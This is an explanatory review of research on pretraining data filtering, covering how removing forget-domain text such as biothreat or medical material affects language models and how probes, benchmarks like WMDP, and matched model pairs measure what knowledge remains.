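# How far pretraining data filtering removes concepts from a model's internal representations

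## What filtering removes and how a concept inside a model is measured

In pretraining data filtering, AI developers delete material on a subject from the training data before they first train a model, so that the model doesn't learn that subject. They usually do this to prevent misuse. For example, a company may want a model that helps with biology research but can't explain how to build a bioweapon, and no prompt can extract a recipe that the model never learned. The unwanted subject is called the forget domain, and everything the model should still learn, including closely related subjects, is called the retain domain.

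Deleting the pages about a concept may not remove the concept from the model. Deleting every page about malaria, for example, still leaves pages about mosquitoes, fevers, tonic water and the Panama Canal, and a model can infer a good deal from these. It might end up with no representation of malaria, a vague one, or a full one pieced together from the remaining pages. Telling these outcomes apart requires methods for measuring the model's internal representations.

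### Where the filter sits

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. It reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "catheter" may take two or three. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the weights start out random. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months.

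Concepts form in a model during training because they help with prediction, and they show up in the numbers the network computes. At each layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers called the activation vector. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines four models with roughly 7 to 32 billion weights, whose activation vectors are between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers long. The vector for an input (often an average over several tokens) is the model's representation of that input. Saying that a model represents malaria means that texts involving malaria produce vectors that differ systematically from those of texts that don't.

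Filtering happens before any of this, while developers collect and clean the raw text. Most filtering at that stage is meant to improve the model overall by removing junk. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, not filtering at all works best for that purpose. Their result does not carry over to a forget domain, where the developer wants the model to become worse at something.

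### One sentence, three treatments

A filter is normally a small classifier that scores text for how likely it is to belong to the forget domain. The developer picks a threshold and removes whatever scores above it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares the main ways of doing this, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring domain to preserve. Suppose a token-level filter for medicine flags "quinine" and "malaria" in this sentence from an imaginary memoir about fishing: "The sailor took quinine for his malaria and went back to mending nets."

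| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level filtering, memoir flagged | Nothing; the whole memoir is gone | Nothing |
| Loss masking | The full sentence | Every token except "quinine" and "malaria" |
| Token removal | "The sailor took ____ for his ____ and went back to mending nets." | Every token except the two blanks |

Document-level filtering is all or nothing. If the memoir as a whole scores below the threshold, the sentence stays in the data untouched; if it scores above, the nets go out with the quinine. The two token-level methods keep the memoir and change the loss. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂, …, the training procedure minimises

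−Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Loss masking stops there. The flagged tokens still sit among the earlier tokens on which each prediction depends, so when the model predicts "and went back to mending nets" it has just read "malaria", and the corrections it receives for those later words also shape how it processes "malaria". Rathi and Radford point out that a model could build a non-trivial representation of the flagged words in this way. Token removal closes that route by putting a placeholder where each flagged token stood, at the price of a text full of holes. Even then the surroundings give something away: a sailor took something for something, and then felt well enough to work.

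### What "gone" can mean

When someone reports that a concept is gone from a model, they may mean any of three things.

A concept can survive filtering at three levels. The weakest is recognition, where the model's activations still distinguish the forget domain from everything else. The next is distinction within the domain, such as between two branches of medicine. The strongest is usable knowledge, the ability to state the facts and work with them. Similarly, someone who knows no Hungarian can pick a Hungarian letter out of a pile of English ones because it looks foreign, but cannot sort Hungarian letters into complaints and invitations or answer them.

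Rathi and Radford measured all three levels. They measured recognition by testing whether activations separate medical from non-medical tokens. For distinctions, they tested whether activations separate tokens from two sections of a medical preprint server, neurology and infectious disease. For usable knowledge, they gave the models multiple-choice questions from medical exams and had another model grade free answers to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. Recognition survived filtering far better than the other two. They suggest this is because the model separates tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't.

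A study that tests only one of the three levels does not show whether filtering removed the concept at the other two. Which level matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants the model to refuse medical questions may be glad that recognition survives, since the model has to recognize such a question before it can decline it. Developers worried about misuse care mostly about the top level.

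### The linear probe

Exams measure usable knowledge directly. The lower levels need an instrument that reads the activations, and the standard one is the linear probe. A researcher collects texts with a known label (1 for medical, 0 for not), runs them through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation vector h of each text at some layer. Then the researcher fits a logistic regression:

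p(label = 1) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct label) over the training texts, usually with an added penalty α‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. The probe's score is its accuracy on texts not used for fitting. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along that direction. As Tsatsos notes, a change in h at right angles to w does not change the output.

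If the probe does well, this shows only that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label. It doesn't show that the model learned the concept or relies on it, for at least four reasons. The probe may have learned the task itself from its labelled examples. The network's architecture may produce vectors the probe can read even when the network is untrained. The label may be obvious from the words of the text, and any representation of the text will carry that information. Or the property may be present in the activations without the model using it. There is a control for each of the first three.

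Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at each occurrence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, though the 71.2% score on random tags shows that linear probes also memorise a lot.

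*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to giving each word a fixed random tag, because "love" then becomes either always a noun or always a verb, which makes the control task little like language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that it is unclear how to extend the method from words to properties of whole sentences. A common alternative is to shuffle the labels across whole examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for a task that tracks whether a count is odd or even, and the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% while the real ones reached 99.97% or more. This check is weaker than it looks, because labels assigned at random to each example cannot be predicted for unseen examples. A control score near chance therefore mostly confirms that the test set has not leaked into the training set. For domain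 vocabulary, the better precaution is to keep the telltale words of the probe's training texts out of its test texts.

Researchers can compare a probe's result with that of the same probe fitted to **an untrained network**, which has the same shape but random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) found that probes on an untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained model at tagging parts of speech, and within 8 points on a much finer set of grammatical tags. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe with enough labelled data can learn to undo the scrambling. When Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag. Reports of probe results should therefore state how much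 labelled data the probe was trained on, and ideally give results for several amounts.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses the theory of random features to show that, under mild conditions, a linear probe can recover a smooth property of the input to any desired accuracy from a sufficiently wide random network. In the paper's simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random units were enough to match a trained network, and real models have thousands. Similarly, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe could partly read the sentiment of film reviews from a language model with fully random weights.

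The third control uses only the surface text, without the model. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and compared them with the same kind of classifier trained on counts of words or short character sequences. On a test set whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the probes' AUC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On a second set of prompts, the margin was as little as 0.03 for one of the models. This control matters most at the recognition level, because medical and non-medical texts differ in vocabulary at least as much as harmful and harmless requests do. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, argues that whenever the label marks a difference between two collections of text, a study needs both shuffled labels and the strongest possible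 surface-text classifier.

None of these baselines can show whether the model uses the property, which is the fourth problem, idleness. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for instance by erasing the property from the activations and checking how the model's predictions change. Belinkov reviews experiments in which a probe had read a property with high accuracy, but erasing the property did little harm to the predictions.

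A low probe score shows only that a weighted sum cannot recover that label at that layer, so Braun treats a failed probe as weak evidence of absence. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where models arrange a concept in some other shape, such as the days of the week in a circle. It also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75%, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The first result alone would suggest that the model represented the board poorly, but it encoded the pieces by player rather than by color.

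### The model that never saw the data

Suppose that a probe distinguishes neurology from infectious disease in a filtered model with 80% accuracy. The controls give a floor for that figure, but they don't show how much of it comes from medical text that slipped past the filter and how much a competent reader of English could achieve without medical training. Only a comparison with a model that never saw the medical text can separate the two. Researchers call such a model the retrained reference. It has the same architecture and is trained from scratch in the same way, but without the forget data. A perfect filter would produce exactly this model. Real filters make mistakes, so a filtered model only approximates it.

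The reference can score better than guessing, which would get 50% on a two-way label. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) gives the best demonstration. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed for tense, keeping the words associated with each tense in the probes' training data out of the test data. The probes scored 78 to 83%.

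Some of this came from outside, because the networks started from ready-made word vectors that other people had computed from ordinary text in all tenses. With random vectors at the start, the scores fell to 61 to 63%, still above chance. The telling comparison is with networks trained on equally many pairs in mixed tenses. Those scored 80 to 83% with the ready-made vectors and 61 to 64% with random ones. Exposure to the contrast had added next to nothing to what the probe could read, and no single score would have revealed it. (Their probe was a small neural network, not a linear one, and their models were not language models, so the percentages themselves don't transfer to filtered language models. The logic does.)

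To measure what filtering removed, one compares the filtered model with a twin trained on the unfiltered data, using the same probe, the same layer or the best layer of each, and as far as possible the same amount of training. To judge whether a removal is complete, one checks whether the model's score matches that of the retrained reference. A score far below the reference would suggest that the method has damaged the model in a way that ignorance of the concept alone would not. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody spends that again to train a control. Studies with proper references therefore use small models; the largest that Rathi and Radford trained has 1.8 billion weights.

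### Unlearning and relearning

The reference matters most for unlearning, the main alternative to filtering. Unlearning changes the weights of a model that has already learned the forget domain so that the model behaves as if it had not. RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison, trains the model further so that its activations on forget-domain text align with a random vector while its activations on other text stay the same.

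A relearning test measures how thoroughly a concept was removed. The tester trains the model further on the missing material and records how much training it takes to restore the ability. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models on medical papers until the loss on such text matched that of the unfiltered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, did the equivalent with viral proteins. Quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights and only its expression had been blocked. But a capable model learns any new subject fairly fast, so here too the comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge.

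## Models trained with and without a body of knowledge

Many filtered models have no unfiltered version to compare them with. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viral genomes out of its training data, and Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have done with them. Three studies compare language models trained with and without a body of factual knowledge. One removed biology related to bioweapons, another a wider range of weapons knowledge, and the third medicine.

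### Biothreat knowledge in a model with 6.9 billion weights

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to produce a model that lacks the biology needed to build a bioweapon. They tested for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions about harmless subjects close to dangerous ones, such as the genetics of viruses, so that the score could serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge without publishing questions about it.

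Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final stage of training on better and more specialised text, which here included many scientific papers and worked questions.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which includes "filoviruses", "canarypox virus" and "memory B cells". A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in the forget domain, and these were pruned to produce the list. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless.

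The two main filtered models differed only in how their annealing data was filtered. In pretraining, both filters deleted every document the keyword list flagged, which came to 8.42% of the total (about 34.5 million documents). The "strong" filter did the same in annealing, without using the classifier, and deleted 9.36% of the documents. The "weak" filter used the classifier in annealing, deleted 4.96% of the documents, and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that they too trained on 550 billion tokens. Even the most thorough version of the pipeline, which used the classifier in both phases, added less than 1% to the compute needed for a training run.

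### Choosing the longest answer

Always picking the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. This is probably because question writers make the correct option true by adding qualifications that wrong options don't need. For example, in a question about what a certain enzyme does in influenza A viruses, the correct option covers two functions, describes the structure of the viral genome, and is the longest of the four.

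Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the full test. Both filtered models scored lower than that, and the unfiltered model scored only 7 points higher. Raw scores are therefore a poor measure of how much biology a model knows, so O'Brien and colleagues built two cleaner versions of the test.

For the first version, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models the four options without the question. The models still chose correctly 50 to 55% of the time. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868 "robust" multiple-choice questions.

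The second version hides the options from the model. In this cloze test, as O'Brien and colleagues describe it, the model reads only the question, and the tester computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation:

score(a) = (1/|a|) · Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here a₁, a₂, … are the tokens of the answer and |a| is its length. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score. Without the division by |a|, long answers would almost always score lower than short ones, because each additional token lowers the total. Some questions make no sense in this form, such as one with "Both A and C" as an option. Removing 197 such questions left 1,076.

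| Questions (chance is 25%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273, multiple choice | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 robust ones | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 in cloze form | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Both filtered models score at chance on the cloze test, where luck alone can easily move a score by 2 points with 1,076 questions. On the robust multiple-choice questions, they still score 9 or 10 points above chance, which is far too large a gap to be luck.

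The formats differ mainly in that a multiple-choice prompt lets the model compare the options. It can rule out the one that fits badly with the others, or pick the one that sounds most like a textbook. The cloze test scores each answer separately, so a model does well only if the question itself makes the right answer more probable. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general tricks for multiple-choice questions also explain why their attempt to raise the filtered models' scores by altering activations worked surprisingly well on multiple choice but failed on cloze.

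The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well a model can score without reading the questions. The best of the three guessing models got 54.7% of the 1,273 questions right this way, or about 696. Excluding the 405 discarded questions, it got 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. The other two got 29% and 27% of the 868 right. A filtered model that reads these robust questions therefore scores about as well as a good guessing model that doesn't read them.

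That doesn't prove that the filtered models know nothing about the subject, because the models that did the guessing were much larger and had read plenty of biology. Someone who knows biology can often pick the one true statement out of four without seeing the question. Some of what looks like a shortcut is therefore knowledge. The results on the 405 guessable questions also support this, since deleting biology text lowered the score on them by 17 to 24 points, even though comparing the lengths of answers requires no biology.

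The cloze test also has a weakness. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on it, 11 points above chance, so the score could not fall far before reaching chance. A fair comparison of the formats uses the share of the above-chance score that filtering removed. That share was 42 to 51% for the multiple-choice rows that cover all the questions or the robust ones. For cloze, it was 84% with the weak filter and 100% with the strong one. The same models can therefore seem to have lost about half the knowledge or all of it, depending on the test format.

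O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filter had caused the drop by also removing exam questions, which would have left the filtered models unfamiliar with the format. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened with the same keyword list. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the 10-point gap between them remained.

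### What the rest of the model lost

O'Brien and colleagues checked the retain domain with four standard tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the sensible continuation of a situation, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
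|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

The weak filter's apparent improvement comes almost entirely from LAMBADA. Scores on that test are erratic in this paper, which elsewhere reports 51.9% for the unfiltered model. On the other three tests the models average 59.0, 58.3 and 59.2%. Removing a twelfth of the training documents caused no measurable harm on these tests, except perhaps the 1.7-point drop on MMLU under the strong filter.

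One would expect filtering to damage general biology, since a keyword list that contains "memory B cells" will delete a good deal of ordinary immunology. O'Brien and colleagues measured general biology separately, using the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the forget domain. They show the result in a bar chart, and their claim of no apparent net loss covers abilities outside biology. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering doesn't harm performance on law and common sense, but weaker evidence about its effect on closely related subjects. They also caution that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

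Two more filtered models used the classifier during pretraining instead of the keyword list alone. The model filtered with the classifier in both phases scored 35.3% on the robust questions and 25.7% on cloze, almost the same as the strong filter, and its average on the four general tests was almost 2 points higher. So the documents that the keyword list deleted but the classifier would have kept had contributed very little knowledge of the forget domain, and deleting fewer documents could apparently have left the model just as ignorant of it.

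### A smaller drop at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The knowledge they tried to remove was broader, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to filter out whole documents, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both models had the same number of training examples.

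They describe the scale only as "a medium model size", without a count of weights or tokens. This is common among companies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' published model descriptions often omit how much data they filtered or how much computing power the filtering used, which makes precise comparisons difficult.

On questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues report this as a reduction of 33%, which is the share of the above-chance score that disappeared:

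1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8/8.7 ≈ 0.33.

The drop is real, since it is several times the margin of error, but its size is uncertain by 5 or 6 percentage points either way, because the whole above-chance score is only 8.7 points and each measurement has an error of 0.4. On the same measure, and also on uncleaned questions, the filters of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42 to 46% of the above-chance score. The two studies' results are perhaps closer than "33% less" and "random-chance-level performance" suggest.

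The unfiltered model scores 33.7%, well below the 46% that always choosing the longest answer gets on the biology part of WMDP. Much of the model's small lead over chance may therefore come from cues in the options, and Chen and colleagues don't report results on a version with those cues removed. If part of the lead came from cues rather than knowledge, filtering could not have removed that part, and the true reduction in knowledge would be larger than 33%.

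To see whether filtering harmed other abilities, Chen and colleagues tested prose, computer code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the threshold they chose, performance did not drop significantly on any of these. Mathematics results were noisy, better than the unfiltered model's at some thresholds and worse at others. When the filter became too aggressive, chemistry and biology declined first, as one would expect of the subjects closest to the filtered material. The reported results look a little better than they should because Chen and colleagues tested many thresholds and then picked a favourable one, and a threshold picked this way tends to do slightly worse on fresh tests.

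### Medicine out, biology in

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of a single size, and Chen and colleagues report results for only one size, so neither study shows whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. This matters because the models that developers worry about are far larger.

Rathi and Radford, whose comparison of document-level and token-level filtering was discussed earlier, trained families of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their forget domain was medicine, which they defined to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology. They kept non-medical genetics and biochemistry, animal behaviour, psychiatry and public health, so a filter that only detected scientific-sounding text would not be enough.

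Their headline result is a compute slowdown: at the largest size, token removal slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 7,000, while document-level filtering slowed it by about 30. The measure rests on a regularity in how language models improve. If L(C) is a model's average loss on medical text after training with an amount of computation C, then for the unfiltered models, roughly,

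L(C) = k · C^(−α),

with constants k and α. To find the slowdown, one takes a filtered model trained with computation C_f, reads off its medical loss, and uses the curve to find the smaller amount C_b with which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

The 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model that used one 7,000th of the training computation. We can convert this into a model size because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. If developers increase the two in step, computation grows with the square of the number of weights, so dividing it by 7,000 means dividing the weights by √7,000, or about 84. On medical text, the filtered model is then equivalent to an unfiltered one with about 22 million weights. By the same arithmetic,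 the model with document-level filtering is equivalent to one with about 330 million. Outside medicine and closely related subjects, both filtered models still perform like unfiltered models with 1.8 billion weights.

Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in computation. The factor of 7,000 therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. If α were 0.05 (a number chosen for illustration), a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 1.56 times as high as the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.19 times as high. The methods rank the same either way, but the gap between them looks much smaller when measured by loss.

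Part of that loss probably also comes from vocabulary. Token removal and loss masking never train the model to predict flagged words, so it assigns words like "catheter" very low probabilities in ordinary medical text. Each such word raises its loss, whatever the model may have learned about hospitals from the surrounding sentences. Document-level filtering leaves many stray medical words in documents that are mostly about other subjects, so the model still learns to predict them. The slowdown therefore measures how poorly the model predicts medical text, which only partly reflects how little medicine it knows.

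### Does filtering keep up with scale?

In these experiments filtering became more effective as the models grew. The medical loss of the filtered models also follows a power law, but with a smaller exponent, which we can call β. Setting the two losses equal gives

k · C_b^(−α) = k′ · C_f^(−β), and so C_f / C_b = constant · C_f^(1 − β/α).

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent 1 − β/α is positive and the slowdown grows with computation. If β were half of α, a hundred times more computation would make the slowdown ten times larger. If the two were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every scale. Intuitively, more training on text without medicine improves a model's performance on medicine much more slowly than its performance on everything else.

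The trend might continue in larger models, but that prediction currently rests on extending a straight line through results from small ones. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of a U-shaped curve, in which filtering works better as models grow to some size and then worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or work it out from a handful of examples in its prompt. They want to see the scaling curves extended beyond 7 billion weights. The experiment of O'Brien and colleagues used models of almost exactly that size, and its filter plainly worked. But results at a single size can't show a trend, and the models in everyday use are larger still.

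In another series of experiments, with models of up to 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford switched on loss masking only partway through training. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, measured as slowdown. A developer can't save effort by filtering only the final phase of training, because much of the subject is already in the weights by then.

### Exams and free answers

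Because loss is abstract, Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. Unlike the models of O'Brien and colleagues, they did so on multiple-choice as well as cloze questions.

Unfamiliarity with the format can't explain this, because all the models had first trained on 122,000 practice questions from other fields, which raised their accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%. More likely, a model with 1.8 billion weights is worse than one with 6.9 billion at finding the answer by comparing the options, or the medical exams contain fewer clues. However, Rathi and Radford note that they needed fairly large models to get any signal from existing exams, so the small unfiltered twin can't have scored far above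 chance, which left little room for filtering to lower the score.

Free-response questions have no answer options to compare. Claude Sonnet 4 graded free responses to health questions, and according to the caption of the results chart, token filtering made them up to 20 times less likely to be correct and about 3 times less likely to be relevant and coherent. Document-level filtering had a smaller effect. The factor of 20 is approximate, because when a ratio's denominator is very small, slight changes in it change the ratio a lot.

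The sample answers are more informative than the ratios. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained with document-level filtering also said food, but named Salmonella and other incorrect causes. The model trained with loss masking said that botulism comes from bullying, peer pressure and social media. The model trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new, larger cell and continued to discuss cell division until it reached the length limit.

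Another question was how to tell a cold from Covid. Both token-filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature, and the one trained with token removal described it as usually below 10°C. The model with document-level filtering also answered as if it meant low temperature, but added coughing and a runny nose. The retain data supplied a valid but nonmedical meaning of the word.

These are only a few answers to a few questions, and small models produce nonsense on many subjects, but the answers suggest that the two methods leave different things behind. After document-level filtering, the model seems to have learned vaguely that botulism is an illness that comes from food and somehow involves bacteria. Cooking pages and news reports that fell below the filtering threshold could easily have supplied that much. After token-level filtering, the model lacks even this outline and produces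 whatever usually follows questions of that form.

### The price in biology

Rathi and Radford measured how filtering affected performance on subjects increasingly distant from medicine, the forget domain. Token-level filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. In free conversation on general topics, the filtered models were about as good as the unfiltered one, or perhaps very slightly worse, though this comparison was run only once. Both kinds of filtering did about equally well on the retained subjects, but the token-filtered models were weaker in medicine, as intended.

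With a stricter filtering threshold, models lost more medical knowledge relative to other knowledge, provided they were large enough to learn the retain domain from the remaining text. They also became somewhat worse overall. A developer with a lot of computing power can therefore use a less precise filter than one with less.

Medicine and biology may be an easy test of this trade-off, because they are separate fields with separate vocabularies that a classifier can learn to tell apart. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives a harder pair, offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. An explanation of how to fix a security hole usually includes most of what someone would need to exploit it. Chen and colleagues also call it an open question how far a filter can single out harmful information when the same science has both harmful and beneficial uses. None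 of the three studies tried to separate two subjects that rely on the same facts.

### What a matched pair can establish

A matched pair of models gives causal evidence because the two differ only in their training data, so a large difference in their scores comes from the data. Comparing existing models could not show this, because models that know less biology usually differ in many other ways.

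The training data differ by slightly more than the forget domain. The filter also removes harmless documents that it flags by mistake, and other text replaces everything removed. In one study the replacement was a second pass over some of the text, and in another it was new text from a larger pool. The measured effect therefore includes both the removal and the replacement. A 10-point drop on 868 questions is reliable without repeated training runs, but a change of 1 or 2 points on MMLU needs them because it could be random variation between runs. Repeating runs is expensive (O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for all their pretraining).

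The larger gap in the evidence is that exams, free answers and the loss on medical text all measure only the model's outputs. A model that scores at chance might still recognise the subject, or have partial knowledge that is too weak to choose between four answers but would speed up later learning. An exam score of 25% can't distinguish these cases from a complete absence of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with no grasp of the neighbouring biology could hardly have used the passage, so a model that scores at chance without it can still have considerable related knowledge. They list what ignorance looks like inside a network as an open problem, and have released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others can investigate.

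## What filters miss and wrongly remove

The filtered models in these comparisons still trained on some data from the forget domain, because every filter misses some of the material it should remove. A model can learn from what the filter misses. Every filter also removes some harmless material, which leaves the model knowing less about neighbouring subjects and limits how far a developer can reduce the misses.

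### Audits of web text

Researchers first studied these mistakes by auditing datasets, examining what a filter kept and removed without training a model on the result. An early audit covered C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web pages. Its makers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes "sex", so the filter can remove health advice for teenagers as well as pornography. The audit tested whether the filter disproportionately removed pages that mention minorities, and found that filtering was associated with a loss of terms that describe vulnerable groups.

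*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compares seven filters on the same text. The researchers drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and located every mention of a person listed in the database Wikidata, about 128,000 per sample. They then counted how many of these mentions each filter would delete.

Two of the filters match words against a list, either the one used for C4 or HateBase, a list of hate-speech terms. Three are classifiers that score sentences for toxicity. The last two keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, without checking for harm. OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from outside the West and minorities within it, such as African Americans.

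| Mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
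| Resemblance to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

All five filters aimed at harm affected one of the two groups of women most, though for Perspective the difference is tiny. Some of this is the filter working as intended. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not in the top five for Western women in the full samples. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as the men whose mentions remained.

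The disagreement between filters matters more for what a model can still learn. The FastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences FastText did. They shared about 950 sentences, a quarter of everything that either flagged. The word lists also differ. C4's list mostly caught pornography, while the most frequent hits from HateBase included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to". A developer who reports having removed toxic text has removed what one filter flagged, and most of what another filter would have flagged may still be there.

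The quality filters increased the share of harmful sentences in the text because they deleted harmful sentences at a lower rate than sentences overall. The Wikipedia filter deleted 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText filter deleted 45% of all sentences but 31% of the harmful ones, which raised the harmful share by about a quarter.

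Nobody labelled the sentences in this study by hand, so it measures how much the filters agree rather than how often each is right. It also covers only named people, from a database that skews towards men and Westerners. Toxicity is also vaguely defined, so a forget domain such as virology, which has its own vocabulary, should be easier to find.

### How much a good filter leaves behind

Recall and precision measure a filter's mistakes on a labelled set of texts. Recall is the share of forget-domain text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that belongs to the forget domain. A filter that removes everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

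*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for the filter that O'Brien and colleagues used to remove biothreat knowledge. If these rates hold for the whole corpus, about 19 million of the roughly 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining data were harmless, and the filter missed about 300,000 documents that it should have removed.

A filter that misses only a small share of its targets still leaves a lot of text at the scale of pretraining. If 1% of a 500-billion-token corpus belongs to the forget domain, a filter with 95% recall leaves 250 million of those 5 billion tokens, more than two thousand novels' worth.

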